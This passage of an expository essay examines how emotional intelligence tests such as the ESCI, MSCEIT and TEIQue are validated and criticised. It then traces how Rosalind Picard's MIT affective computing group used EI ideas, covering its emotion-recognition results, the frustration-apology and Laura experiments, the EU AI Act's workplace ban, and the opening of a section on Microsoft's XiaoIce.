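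Very different ratings can produce the same average. Ruth would also get a 7 if three colleagues gave her 9 and Owen gave her 1. Researchers normally check that raters agree before averaging their answers, but Boyatzis thinks this is the wrong check for his test, because a subordinate and a boss see different sides of a person and ought to disagree. He would instead check that the questionnaire works the same way for each group of raters.

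This position makes sense for a coach, who may learn most from the gap between Owen's ratings and the others'. It is harder to defend when the ratings are averaged into a score, because if the raters barely agree, the average depends heavily on which raters Ruth chose.

### What the statistics show about the ECI and ESCI

Researchers usually report a test's **reliability**, the consistency of its scores, as Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Six items with an average correlation of .40 give an alpha of 2.4 / 3, or .80, which most researchers consider good. When people rated themselves on the revised ECI, alpha ranged from .62 for adaptability to .87 for change catalyst. When colleagues rated them, it ranged from .80 for emotional self-awareness to .95 for empathy.

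Colleagues' ratings are therefore more consistent, partly because averaging several raters removes individual quirks. But raters also treated the empathy items as almost the same question, since an alpha of .95 with about five and a half items per scale implies that the items correlate at nearly .80. Boyatzis, Goleman and Rhee themselves describe a possible reason, the **halo effect**, in which people assume that an effective person must have all the other good qualities too. Similarly, a rater who simply likes Ruth would answer very consistently.

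**Factor analysis** tests whether the items group together as the theory predicts. It looks for sets of answers that rise and fall together and treats each set as evidence of a shared cause, or factor. Boyatzis reports analyses of more than 60,000 ratings by others and nearly 6,000 self-ratings on the ESCI. The CFI, a common index of how well a model fits the data, has a maximum of 1, and many researchers want at least .90. The ESCI scored .91 for ratings by others but only .85 for self-ratings, and the university edition scored .92 and .88. Another index, RMSEA, showed a good fit in all four cases. The predicted structure therefore fits ratings by others reasonably well and self-ratings rather less well.

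Goleman's four domains do worse in these tests. Ratings on a later version of the ECI fell mainly into two large clusters. One combined emotional self-awareness, accurate self-assessment, transparency, empathy, developing others and teamwork. The other combined achievement orientation, inspirational leadership, change catalyst and optimism. *Measuring social and emotional intelligence competencies in the Indian context* (2012) also found two factors, using data from 400 managers in manufacturing and services. The clusters seem to be about getting on with people and getting things done. In the 1950s, long before anyone rated leaders on emotional intelligence, researchers at Ohio State University found a similar pair when they asked subordinates to describe their leaders.

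Boyatzis answers that a workplace can change which competencies go together. In a bank that cares mostly about financial results, emotional self-control might accompany empathy and teamwork, while in a college it might also accompany inspirational leadership. If he is right, "self-management" refers to different things in a bank and in a college, and a company can't compare its managers' domain scores with those from elsewhere.

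Much of the favourable evidence comes from people connected with the test. Boyatzis declares a proprietary interest in it, and he relies on his own papers and several doctoral dissertations from his university. Truninger and colleagues, who include Boyatzis, also cite an independent study by Byrne and colleagues (2007) as evidence that the inventory is valid. The study only partly supports this claim. Self-ratings on the ECI had small relationships with the five broad personality traits and none with general mental ability, so they did not simply duplicate existing tests. They also correlated slightly with behaviour in a group discussion, coworkers' ratings of managerial skill, and the number of promotions a person had received. But when Byrne's team held personality and age constant, all but one of these correlations disappeared.

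### Two other tests with the same name

The main test of the ability model is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), a 141-item test from 2002. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement with 83 scored questions of 12 types. Test-takers watch a short video of a face and identify the emotion, put emotions in order of intensity, work out which feelings combine into a more complex one, or read a story and choose the response most likely to produce a particular feeling. A test-taker might have to pick the best way to calm a frightened colleague, but the scoring doesn't include colleagues' reports of whether they do this in practice.

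People who take Petrides's Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue) agree or disagree with statements about themselves, such as "Expressing my emotions with words is not a problem for me," and there are no right answers.

Ruth could easily do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. She might believe she is hopeless with people, solve every problem on the MSCEIT, and get middling ratings from her colleagues.

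### Tests that barely agree

Mayer and colleagues had 3,000 adults in the United States and Canada take the MSCEIT 2 and then rate themselves on 28 statements, including "I am an expert at reading other people's emotions." The researchers expected a correlation of no more than .25 between test scores and self-ratings, but the correlation was −.07.

Marc Brackett and Mayer had reported a similar pattern in 2003, after giving college students the original MSCEIT and two questionnaires, Reuven Bar-On's EQ-i and a shorter one by Nicola Schutte and colleagues. Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, concluded that performance tests and self-reports of EI show little or no convergence, as often happens elsewhere in psychology.

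The right-hand column of the table gives each correlation in a more concrete form, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Two tests with nothing in common would have a figure of 50 percent.

| Scores compared | Correlation | Share of the top half on one test who are also in the top half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT and MSCEIT 2 | .69 (after statistical corrections) | 74% |
| EQ-i and Schutte's questionnaire | .43 | 64% |
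| MSCEIT and EQ-i | .21 | 57% |
| MSCEIT and Schutte's questionnaire | .18 | 56% |
| MSCEIT 2 and self-ratings of the same skills | −.07 | 48% |

The **jingle fallacy** is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. It has practical consequences for emotional intelligence testing. A company that chose its "emotionally intelligent" staff with a questionnaire would pick quite different people from one that used the MSCEIT. Evidence about one kind of test also can't support another. For example, the finding that ability scores help in jobs with high emotional labour is no reason to believe that a high ESCI rating does.

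In his 2018 paper, Boyatzis argues that the ESCI covers the same ground as the other tests by matching its competencies to their scales. He pairs eight of the twelve, including adaptability and teamwork, with a single part of the MSCEIT, managing emotions. But he compares only names and definitions, and the table above shows that these are weak evidence that two scales measure the same thing.

A weak correlation between two tests may mean that one is wrong, that both are wrong, or that each is a good measure of something different. Most of the objections that follow are attempts to decide between these possibilities.

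### Too broad to be one thing

The organisational psychologist Edwin Locke argued in 2005 that emotional intelligence is an invalid concept because its advocates had included too many different qualities for them to form a single concept.

The objection is strong against Goleman's list. The competencies range from noticing a feeling to inspiring an organisation, and Boyatzis says he and his colleagues left out others, such as risk orientation and diagnostic reasoning, because they judged these not central to EI. The definitions are also loose. CREIO's *Emotional and Social Competence Inventory (ESCI)*, a page by the research body behind the EI Consortium's website, describes positive outlook as persistence in the face of setbacks, while Boyatzis describes it as seeing the good side of things and of the future, which a persistent person may not do.

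Boyatzis replies that EI, like personality, has several levels: a person's emotional ability, their self-image, and the habits that others can see. This would explain why the tests disagree. But levels of a single thing should be related somehow, and the correlation of −.07 suggests that ability and self-image are barely related. Boyatzis has described three subjects worth studying, but he hasn't shown that they are levels of the same thing.

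Locke had a different objection to the ability model. He thought there was no separate emotional intelligence, only ordinary intelligence applied to emotions. Carolyn MacCann and colleagues tested this in 2014 by giving nearly 700 college students the MSCEIT and tests of other mental abilities. They examined where EI fits in the standard hierarchy of intelligence, which places general intelligence above broad abilities such as verbal and visual ability. EI fitted as another broad ability. Psychologists find it useful to measure verbal ability separately, even though one could also describe it as ordinary intelligence applied to words.

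Mayer and colleagues preregistered a prediction that a single factor would fit the MSCEIT 2 data, but it didn't (CFI .87, against their target of .92). A model with four factors, one for each part of the theory, did fit, as did a model that placed an overall EI factor above the four. The factors for understanding and managing emotions correlated at .91, so they are almost the same, whereas perceiving emotions correlated with the other three at only .52 to .57.

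The test's overall alpha of .88 is weaker support than it seems. Alpha rises with the number of questions, and by the formula above, 83 questions reach .88 with an average correlation of only about .08 between them. High reliability therefore can't establish whether a test measures one thing. IQ test questions also correlate weakly with one another, so this problem isn't peculiar to EI tests. The factor analyses are better evidence, and they support one loosely connected ability, with reading faces and postures as a peripheral part.

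### Personality and IQ under a new name

In 1998, Michael Davies, Lazar Stankov and Richard Roberts compared early EI measures with tests of personality and intelligence. They found that the questionnaires mostly reproduced familiar personality traits and that the performance tests were unreliable. They concluded that "little remains of emotional intelligence that is unique and psychometrically sound". The management scholar John Antonakis similarly argued that EI would not predict who leads well once researchers accounted for IQ and the five broad personality traits.

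This criticism has held up well for mixed questionnaires. Boyatzis reports a study in which the five traits predicted scores on the short EQ-i with a multiple correlation of .79, or about 62 percent of the variance. He also cites Webb and colleagues (2013), who found that personality and general mental ability together explained two thirds of the variance in EQ-i scores but only 14 percent of the variance in MSCEIT scores. MSCEIT scores therefore reflect something that the older tests do not measure, although part of it is random error.

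Petrides accepts the overlap. He defines trait EI as part of personality, so a TEIQue unrelated to personality would be a failure. He has to show that grouping the emotional parts of personality together is useful, but not that they are an intelligence.

Boyatzis argues that colleagues' ratings avoid the problem because they show no consistent relationship with personality or mental ability. Among dental students, for instance, admission test scores were unrelated to ESCI ratings. His evidence that the ratings predict work performance beyond IQ and personality is less consistent. They explained an extra 31 percent of the variance among 40 engineers, but 3 percent among 60 sales executives.

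The two camps also disagree about the criteria emotional intelligence should meet. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso proposed in 1999 that an intelligence should involve mental performance, correlate positively with other intelligences, and increase with age and experience. Boyatzis and his colleague Fabio Sala instead asked that EI be observable in behaviour, related to particular nerve and hormone systems, related to outcomes in life and work, and sufficiently different from personality. So a near-zero correlation with IQ counts in the ESCI's favour for Boyatzis, but on Mayer's criteria it means that the ESCI does not measure an intelligence. Mayer's position fits the word "intelligence" better. Goleman's competencies may be valuable habits, but it is odd to call them a form of intelligence and then offer their independence from intelligence as evidence.

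### Can people judge their own skill?

The result from the 3,000 adults is a problem for any test that asks people to rate their own emotional skill. One likely reason for the result is that people need emotional skill to judge their own. A manager who misses the signs that he is frightening his staff will also miss the evidence that he is bad at reading people.

Petrides can answer that self-perceptions matter whether or not they are accurate. Someone who believes she handles stress badly may avoid stressful jobs. This answer is sound as long as nobody reports TEIQue scores as measures of skill.

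Boyatzis's solution is to ask other people, and he supports it with Steven Miller's dissertation on 100 future leaders of family businesses. The leaders rated themselves on the ESCI, and 350 colleagues and relatives rated them too. The EI scores the raters gave strongly predicted how effective a leader seemed, with a standardised coefficient of .64, but did not predict how engaged the leader felt at work. The leaders' self-ratings predicted engagement, at .48, but not effectiveness.

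Boyatzis concludes that ratings by others are the better guide to performance. However, the raters judged the leaders' effectiveness as well as their EI, and the leaders reported their own engagement. Each group's opinion of EI predicted only that group's other opinions, as one would expect if people answer both questionnaires according to their general feeling about someone. Miller ran a statistical check for this and found little sign of it. Comparing the ratings with a record that none of the raters had produced, such as the company's accounts, would have been a more convincing check.

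### Who decides the right answer?

An ability test needs correct answers, which are difficult to establish for questions about emotions. In one invented item, a woman who has lost a promotion to a colleague raises her glass to him at a party, smiling only with her mouth, and test takers are asked what she mainly feels. The table shows how three scoring methods might treat their answers.

| Answer | Share of the public choosing it | Share of experts choosing it | Credit from an expert panel after discussion |
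|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | .55 | .12 | 0 |
| Envy | .30 | .81 | 2 |
| Sadness | .10 | .05 | 1 |
| Surprise | .05 | .02 | 0 |

Under general consensus scoring, a test-taker's score on an item is the share of the public who gave the same answer. For example, if 55 percent of the public take a smile at face value and 30 percent notice that the eyes don't match it, the first answer scores .55 and the second .30. The most perceptive people therefore lose points on every item that most people get wrong, and the person with the most typical opinions scores highest. A program trained on what large numbers of people have written might do very well on such a test just by giving typical answers.

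Mayer and colleagues had defended this method by arguing that emotional expressions and language evolved for communication, so their meaning is whatever people generally take it to be. This is plausible for an open scowl, but it works badly for the woman at the party, who is trying to mislead people.

For the original MSCEIT they recommended expert consensus instead. Experts took the test separately, and a test-taker who chose an answer that 81 percent of them had chosen received .81. On the invented item, this method puts the perceptive person well ahead. But the experts might agree because they had read the same textbooks, and nobody could earn a high score on items that divided them.

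Researchers have tried other answer keys. One method was to ask the person herself, so that envy is correct if the woman says she felt envy. Mayer's group gave this up because few questions suit it and some people respond in unusual ways. She might also refuse to admit it. MacCann and Roberts took the answers for their test of emotional understanding from a theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, in which an emotion follows from how a person appraises a situation, for example whether an event was unwanted and whether somebody else caused it. According to *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, a 2019 review of EI tests, the test's alpha was .71 in a sample of 207 students. The key is only as good as the theory, which might give the answer "anger" at the party because somebody else made the decision.

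The MSCEIT 2 uses what its developers call veridical scoring, meaning scoring against the truth. Eight psychologists who had published on emotion received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising the research on each part of the test. They marked each possible answer, discussed their disagreements, and discarded items with no clear answer. This is much better than counting votes because the experts had to give reasons and consult evidence.

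The new key still relies on agreement among experts. Real emotional situations are often ambiguous, so a test that discards ambiguous ones leaves out some of the cases where insight matters most. The developers also changed the scoring for reasons unrelated to whether the answers were true. When the video questions proved too easy, they stopped giving credit for answers that the panel had considered partly right. Even with the new key, the test still measures people with low ability more precisely than people with high ability.

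Petrides makes a more radical objection, that emotional experience is subjective and so nobody can score questions about it like arithmetic. He is right about some questions, such as whether someone was frightened in a meeting, which only that person can say for certain. But many emotional questions are about causes and consequences, such as whether a public accusation will make a colleague more cooperative, and research can answer those at least roughly.

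### Knowing and doing

Someone who knows the best response to an angry colleague may still shout at him. The MSCEIT can measure only that knowledge, because test-takers solve its problems on a screen, when they aren't angry.

Mayer and colleagues do not see this as a defect. Psychologists measure other kinds of intelligence by giving people problems and checking the answers, and they still accept reasoning tests even though intelligent people sometimes act foolishly. Truninger and colleagues quote a comparison that matches Goleman's distinction between potential and competency, in which ability EI is the potential and the competencies show how much of it a person has realised. On this view the MSCEIT and the ESCI complement each other, and Ruth's coach would take a gap between her two scores to mean that she knows what to do but needs practice.

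The objection has more force if the MSCEIT measures one narrow kind of knowledge. Mayer and colleagues gave both versions of the test to 221 adults, about two weeks apart. The new "managing" scores correlated more strongly with the old "understanding" scores (.87) than with the old "managing" scores (.61). The new "perceiving" scores also correlated more strongly with the old "understanding" scores (.77) than with the old "perceiving" scores (.41). The old "understanding" section consisted of multiple-choice questions about how emotions combine and change, so the new test may depend heavily on verbal knowledge of emotions, even where the questions show faces. The developers interpreted the results more favourably, as a sign that the new version preserves and clarifies what the old one measured. Neither interpretation is certain, because the sample was small and well educated, and the researchers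 had adjusted the correlations upward to allow for measurement error and a narrow range of scores.

Boyatzis's early method measured behaviour by having trained coders score videotaped group exercises. This avoids both self-flattery and favourable ratings from loyal colleagues whom the participant has picked, but its cost led him to use the questionnaire instead.

### What the word "measure" can still mean

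The ESCI measures how often colleagues chosen by a person say they see certain behaviour in that person. Trait questionnaires such as the TEIQue measure how people see their own emotional life. Korn Ferry itself limits the use of ESCI scores to personal development and excludes hiring, promotion, performance appraisal and pay. This makes sense, because colleagues would answer differently if they knew that someone's salary depended on their answers.

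The MSCEIT 2 has the best claim to measure a skill, reasoning about emotions, but it measures any one person's skill only approximately. Its scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores. The true level of a person who scores 130 is probably between about 115 and 145, and that of a person who scores 85 is probably between about 76 and 94. Because the test's reliability is .88, two people's scores must differ by about 14 points before one can be fairly confident that their abilities differ. Its developers warn against treating scores for "connecting emotions", one of the test's four parts, as diagnostic of an individual, and they expect to have to modify the test for other countries and languages.

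None of the tests can supply an "EQ" in the popular sense of a single number for how emotionally intelligent somebody is. Even on the two versions of the MSCEIT, the 221 adults who took both had different average scores, 104 on the old version and 114 on the new one.

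## Rosalind Picard's affective computing group at MIT

Rosalind Picard, at the MIT Media Laboratory, borrowed a list of emotional skills without settling whether those skills add up to one measurable trait. Her group's papers from 1995 to about 2005 show which parts of Goleman's framework she used and what she used them for.

### An idea older than Goleman's book

Picard came to emotion through research on perception, not through Goleman. In *Affective Computing*, an introduction she wrote in 2010 for the first issue of a journal on the subject, she recalled building computer vision systems in the early 1990s. Her programs could detect edges and motion but could not work out what a person would find interesting. One Christmas she read a book by the neurologist Richard Cytowic about people who feel shapes when they taste food, and learned that brain regions central to emotion also take part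 in perception. She was reluctant to pursue the idea because she was a woman in engineering coming up for tenure and feared that colleagues would stop taking her seriously. She looked for somebody else, "ideally male and established", to take up the subject. When she submitted an essay about it to a journal, one reviewer suggested that it was better suited to an in-flight magazine. She still renamed her research group "Affective Computing" in August 1995.

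The essay became an MIT technical report, *Affective Computing*, that same year. In it, Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that slows down when it detects a frustrated pupil. She argued for such machines mainly from neurology, citing, among other evidence, Antonio Damasio's patients with frontal-lobe damage, who had normal intelligence but too little emotion and made disastrous decisions. None of the report's 62 references is to Goleman, Salovey or Mayer.

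In the introduction to *Affective Computing* (1997), Picard took her definition of emotional intelligence from Salovey and Mayer and credited Goleman with the argument that emotional abilities predict success in life better than IQ does. A few lines after giving this narrow definition, she used Goleman's broader version, listing self-motivation, empathy, self-awareness, impulse control, persistence and social deftness as parts of emotional intelligence. She also warned that such abilities were hard to test and that no widely accepted tests existed.

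*Thinking About Emotional Machines*, a review of Picard's work in MIT Technology Review, said that she seemed to rely on Goleman's model of emotion, in which people can reason about their feelings. The 1995 report makes that doubtful, since she had most of her programme before she cited him. Goleman supplied a popular name for the skills she wanted machines to have and a reason for outsiders to care.

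### The opening claim and how it travelled

Opening a paper with that reason became standard. Writing in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 2000, Picard reported the recent argument that emotional skills are more important than mathematical and verbal ones, but added that this would depend on the situation and on what the user wants to do. She was sure only that these skills matter between people, and that an exchange without them tends to seem frustrating and rather stupid.

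The reservation soon disappeared. *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence* (2001), by Picard, Vyzas and Healey, describes EI in its abstract as "argued to be even more important than mathematical and verbal intelligences" and concludes that machine intelligence needs it too. Picard repeated the comparison in the abstract of a 2004 talk, *Toward Machines with Emotional Intelligence*. Other engineers made similar claims. Maja Pantic and Leon Rothkrantz of Delft University of Technology began a much-cited 2003 survey of the field by saying that recognizing other people's feelings is the core of EI, and that EI is perhaps the most important part of intelligence for dealing successfully with people. Their claim is easier to defend than Picard's, but it is close to a truism.

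The evidence that EI matters more than IQ is weak, but the group's engineering does not depend on that comparison. It depends on a claim Picard took from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University, that people treat computers socially. In one of their experiments, a computer gave people a short lesson and then asked them to rate its teaching. People rated it more kindly than when a different computer asked, just as they judge a person more kindly to their face. Even computer science students did this, though they knew the machine had no feelings. If people behave this way, a program that ignores their irritation will annoy them as a rude colleague would.

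### Picard's five skills

In a 2005 talk, Picard explained the skills of emotional intelligence by describing a character who barges into your office when you are busy, offers useless advice and ignores your growing annoyance. When you tell him to go away, he winks and does a little dance. *Affective computing* (Picard, 2003), a reply to her critics, identifies this character as the Office assistant, Microsoft's animated paperclip. The paperclip fails to recognise the user's annoyance, fails to respond to it, and expresses an emotion at the wrong moment.

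In her slides for the talk *Emotional Intelligence in Agents and Interactive Computers*, Picard lists five skills and credits them jointly to Salovey and Mayer (1990) and Goleman (1995). Beside the last two skills she added the condition "if 'have emotion'". The table compares her list with the two works she credits.

| Picard's skill | Closest match in Salovey and Mayer | Closest match in Goleman's 1995 domains | What engineers at MIT built |
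|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing emotions | Expressing emotion | None | Laura, an animated exercise adviser |
| Recognising emotions | Appraising emotion in others | Recognizing emotions in others | Body sensors, a chair that detects posture |
| Handling another's emotions | Regulating emotion in others | Handling relationships, in part | A program that comforts frustrated users, and Laura |
| Regulating emotions (if the machine has any) | Regulating one's own emotion | Managing emotions | Little in this period |
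| Utilising emotions (if the machine has any) | Using emotion to solve problems | Motivating oneself | Warning signals in a colleague's robot |

Picard's list follows the 1990 paper almost item by item. Goleman's domain of handling relationships covers leading a team and settling disputes, but her version covers only handling the feelings of the person using the computer. Her list omits his domain of knowing one's own emotions.

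Goleman treats self-awareness as the basis of the other skills, so for him its absence would be a serious gap, but a machine with no anger to notice can do without it. Picard used the Macintosh to illustrate that a machine can easily express an emotion without having one, which people find hard to do. For years the Macintosh displayed a smile whenever it started up successfully, though few people thought it was actually pleased. She therefore thought it was much harder for a computer to know when to smile than to produce the smile.

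### Recognition: eight emotions and 81 percent

The group's best-known result came from one student who had learned an acting technique. Over about thirty days she regularly wore four sensors, which recorded her muscle tension, the pulse of blood through her skin, her skin's electrical conductivity (which rises with sweating) and her breathing. In each session a computer voice led her through eight states: no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence. She chose beforehand what to think of for each one, such as a blank sheet of paper for no emotion, Beethoven's "Ode to Joy" for joy and a particular person for anger. The list came from the inventor Manfred Clynes, who had found that people press a button with a different pattern of force for each state. Picard admits that mainstream emotion theorists would not accept the list.

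The main technical difficulty was that the student's bodily signals changed from day to day. Different emotions on the same day often produced more similar readings than the same emotion on different days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her skin conductance is 8 for anger and 7 for joy on Monday, but 5 for anger and 4 for joy on Tuesday. A rule that calls anything above 6 anger gets Monday's joy and Tuesday's anger wrong, although anger was higher than joy on both days. *Affective Pattern Classification* (Vyzas and Picard, 1998) reported that the best method for distinguishing all eight states was about 49 percent accurate, 3.9 times the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. New features and algorithms that allowed for the daily shifts raised accuracy to 81 percent.

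Since a 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, many psychologists had believed that bodily signals show only how aroused someone is. In the MIT group's work, the signals also separated pleasant from unpleasant states at similar levels of arousal. For comparison, people hearing speech with the words obscured identify the emotion only about 60 percent of the time when choosing from about eight.

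Picard herself wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that a computer can recognise people's emotions with 80 percent accuracy. Each condition of the experiment made the task easier than everyday life:

- **One person.** The program learned from the student and was right about the student. People's bodies differ, so it would have had to start again with anybody else, as early speech recognisers did with each new speaker.
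- **Deliberate emotion.** She produced each feeling on cue, sitting still, for several minutes. Everyday anger arrives unannounced, mixed with other feelings, and perhaps while the person is climbing stairs, which also speeds the heart. And the only evidence that she felt grief was that she had tried to.
- **Forced choice.** The program had to pick one of eight labels. Had she been bored or confused, it would still have answered with something like "hate" or "reverence".
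- **Fixed order.** The eight states came in the same sequence every time. Sweat and muscle tension can drift over a half-hour session, so the program may partly have learned how far into the session she was.

A fifth problem appears only outside the laboratory, where some emotions occur more often than others. Suppose a detector is right 81 percent of the time both when an employee is angry and when she isn't, and she is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments. It would catch about 41 of the 50, but it would also raise false alarms in 19 percent of the other 950, or about 181. Fewer than one in five of its alarms would be correct.

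Picard's group then shifted from naming emotions to trying to distinguish a user for whom all was going well from one who had just hit an annoying problem, whatever mixture of feelings each state involved. In one experiment, people solved easy visual puzzles against the clock for a $100 prize while the mouse occasionally seemed to stick. Raul Fernandez trained a program on each person's pulse and skin conductance, and it distinguished the sticking episodes from smooth running better than chance in 21 of 24 people, though far from perfectly.

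By 2005 the results included tests on people who were not in the training data. A chair with pressure sensors recognised nine postures in new children with 89 to 97 percent accuracy, and classified whether a child was interested, losing interest or taking a break with 69 to 83 percent accuracy. Body signals combined with driving behaviour indicated stress levels with up to 96 percent accuracy across twelve drivers. Detecting interest or stress is a coarser task than naming one of eight emotions, but closer to what a tutoring system or a car would need to detect.

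### Handling: the apology experiment

Jonathan Klein, a student of Picard's, worked on what a computer should do once somebody is frustrated. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) described a test with 70 people, most of them MIT students according to the group's teaching notes. Participants came to try a new web game, with a chance of winning $100, and were told that success depended on intelligence. The game was deliberately dull, and for half of them it also kept freezing while the clock kept running.

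After five minutes each person filled in one of three on-screen questionnaires of similar length and equally friendly tone:

- The "ignore" version asked closed questions and gave no chance to mention the freezing.
- The "vent" version let people report the problem and say how they felt.
- The "affect-support" version also replied. It named the feeling ("it sounds like you felt really frustrated"), asked whether that was right, sympathised, and finished with an apology from "this computer" for its part in the bad experience.

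The program had no face or voice and never called itself "I", because the researchers did not want to imply that it had a self.

Everyone then had to play the game again, this time with no freezes, for at least three minutes, after which they could leave or go on for up to twenty. The researchers reasoned that people who are still angry with someone cut the meeting short, so longer play would mean less frustration. The affect-support group played significantly longer than either of the other groups, and venting did no better than being ignored. Leaving aside the effect of the freezing, the type of questionnaire accounted for about a fifth of the variation in playing time, by a calculation from the published statistics, which is a large effect for a few lines of text.

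It is less certain whether the program relieved frustration. People whose first game had frozen played the second one longer, on average, than people whose game had run smoothly. Klein and colleagues plausibly attributed this to pleasant surprise that the game now worked, but that would mean playing time measures more than frustration. The sympathetic program also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen, and the increase was not detectably greater among people whose game had. Kind words may have made people more willing to do the computer a favour.

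The program asked people how frustrated they were and chose a reply to match, rather than detecting their frustration itself. The sensing experiments detected frustration but did not respond to it. Klein's team listed combining the two as a next step.

The paper cites Goleman, one of its four references, to support the statement that negative emotions harm productivity, learning and well-being. The comforting technique came instead from research on active listening, in which a listener restates what the speaker seems to feel and lets the speaker correct it.

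Picard called the result "disturbing" as well as useful. A visitor from a large computer firm told her that customers who had trouble and received good support were more likely to buy the brand again than customers who had no trouble. A company could take this as a reason to ship unfinished products with sympathetic software. She thought users would soon see through an agent that kept sympathising without fixing anything, but might not see through a program in the role of a friend, because people don't expect a friend to fix the problem.

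### Laura, the exercise adviser

Timothy Bickmore, a doctoral student, built Laura, an animated character who encouraged people to exercise more. A total of 101 people took part in a month-long trial with daily sessions. For some, Laura made small talk, asked how they were feeling and responded, and used more familiar language as the weeks passed. Others had a Laura who gave the same exercise advice without these relationship skills.

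After both 7 and 27 days, people who used the sociable Laura agreed more strongly that she liked and cared about them and that they and Laura trusted and respected each other. They also had a stronger wish to continue working with her. They rated her as more caring even though, Picard reports, Laura was open about her limited abilities and users rightly doubted she had feelings.

The trial lasted long enough for novelty to wear off, so it is better evidence than one afternoon with a dull game. It is evidence that people's feelings about the adviser changed. In her slides, Picard credited the agents in general with a rise in physical activity compared with a control group, and the sociable version only with the extra bonding, liking and trust. A health service would want to know whether people who feel closer to Laura also walk further.

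Of the group's systems, Laura comes nearest to Goleman's domain of handling relationships, but it showed only the outward signs of the genuine concern for others that his competencies are supposed to rest on. Picard's own list of worries included "deception", "manipulation vs. support of feelings" and the possibility that people would come to prefer machines to people. She also worried about "computational prozac", meaning software that soothes away dissatisfaction that might have led people to change something. Emre makes much the same complaint about mindfulness training for overworked staff.

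The slides for *Handling frustration, Relational and Caring computers, Empathy*, from Picard's course as MIT OpenCourseWare recorded it in 2015, list the same five skills and add her 1997 book to the credits. Students are also asked to consider the criticism that a machine cannot succeed at empathy because it cannot feel what people feel, and to think of a case in which one person empathizes successfully with another without being able to feel what the other feels.

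### The two conditional skills

A machine can regulate and use emotions only if it has them. In 1995 Picard described a dilemma: Damasio's studies of patients suggested that a machine without emotion would never decide sensibly, but a machine with too much emotion might turn on its makers. By 2003 she was stressing her serious doubts that machines would have feelings at all.

She did see a use for mechanisms that do part of an emotion's job. Her Media Lab colleague Cynthia Breazeal was working on the controller for an expensive robot that had 61 independently movable joints and could easily damage itself. Breazeal wanted to give the robot internal warning signals that would steer it away from harmful movements, much as fear does for an animal. Salovey and Mayer had mentioned this use of emotion in computers in 1990. It does not require the machine to have an inner life, and researchers still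 disagree about whether today's language models have anything like emotions.

### Can a machine read a feeling from outside?

In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published the strongest criticism of emotion recognition, a review of research on facial expressions called *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They argued that anger can be inferred from a scowl only if angry people scowl reliably, people don't scowl for other reasons, and both hold across cultures and situations. They found the evidence weak on all three counts. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they concentrate or have the sun in their eyes.

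Similar doubts apply to body signals as well as faces. A 2018 analysis by Erika Siegel, Barrett and others pooled many laboratory studies and found no consistent bodily pattern for each emotion. Picard's 81 percent result is compatible with that finding. One student's anger may have a stable bodily pattern, once the program allows for daily shifts, even if angry people in general share none. The finding does conflict with selling a single detector for everybody.

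Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2019 that much of the trouble comes from studying only six emotions and a few standard faces. They argued that faces, voices and bodies together express many more emotions, which blend into one another, and that richer measurements would capture more. Such measurements would probably improve recognition, but they would not help with someone who is hiding her feelings or whose face at rest looks cross.

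Picard had answered a version of this objection in 2003, when critics told her that people's expressions were too individual and variable to read. She compared emotion with the weather. Forecasters constantly measure wind, pressure and humidity but name only striking combinations such as blizzards, and a forecast can be useful without being perfect. In her slides, she also included reasoning about the situation as part of recognizing emotion. For example, a colleague is probably angry at Bob if he has just thwarted a goal that mattered to her. Barrett's team also stressed context. Picard noted that a computer can ask when it is unsure.

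Picard's best reply depends on how the technology is used. A software company that wants to know which of two designs frustrates people more can average over hundreds of users, and many individual errors will cancel out. An employer who wants to know whether a particular employee resents her manager can't average over many people, and the employee bears the consequences of an error.

### What European law now forbids

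The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act permits emotion recognition elsewhere, such as in shops, but classes it as high-risk.

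The Act's preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings of these systems, matching the three criteria Barrett's team applied. It also cites the unequal power between employers and staff, and between schools and pupils.

That second reason conflicts with Picard's own ethical safeguard, which was to give people a choice. When her group asked nine regular users of a large software package how they would like to signal annoyance, five wanted a button, four wanted something to hit or squeeze, and none chose a camera. She concluded that people must control whether and how a machine senses their feelings. The ban has no exception for employees who agree, presumably because employees find it hard to refuse their boss.

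Some of the group's systems would now be illegal in a European school or office. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list inferring students' interest and attention, which was the purpose of the sensor chair, as an example of a forbidden use. A stress monitor for professional drivers would have to qualify under the safety exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly. But the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture and heartbeats. The ban therefore doesn't cover Klein's program, which worked from what people told it, or a chatbot that infers from typed words alone that an employee is miserable and then comforts her.

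## Microsoft's XiaoIce chatbot

In May 2014, Microsoft launched a comforting chatbot in China called XiaoIce, Chinese for "Little Ice". It later released versions in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia. Picard's group tested its programs on about a hundred people at most, whereas Microsoft's engineers could change XiaoIce and see how millions of people responded. Microsoft spun XiaoIce off as a separate company in 2020.

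### What its makers took from Goleman

Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, argued that a social chatbot should be a companion people connect with emotionally, and that it therefore needs "a sufficient EQ". They cited Goleman's 1995 and 1998 books, Beldoch, Gardner and *A Critique of Emotional Intelligence*, but did not discuss the criticism. From this they drew four requirements: empathy, social skills, personality, and the integration of EQ with IQ.

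| Goleman's five domains in 1998 | Closest requirement for a social chatbot |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None |
| Self-regulation | None |
| Motivation | None |
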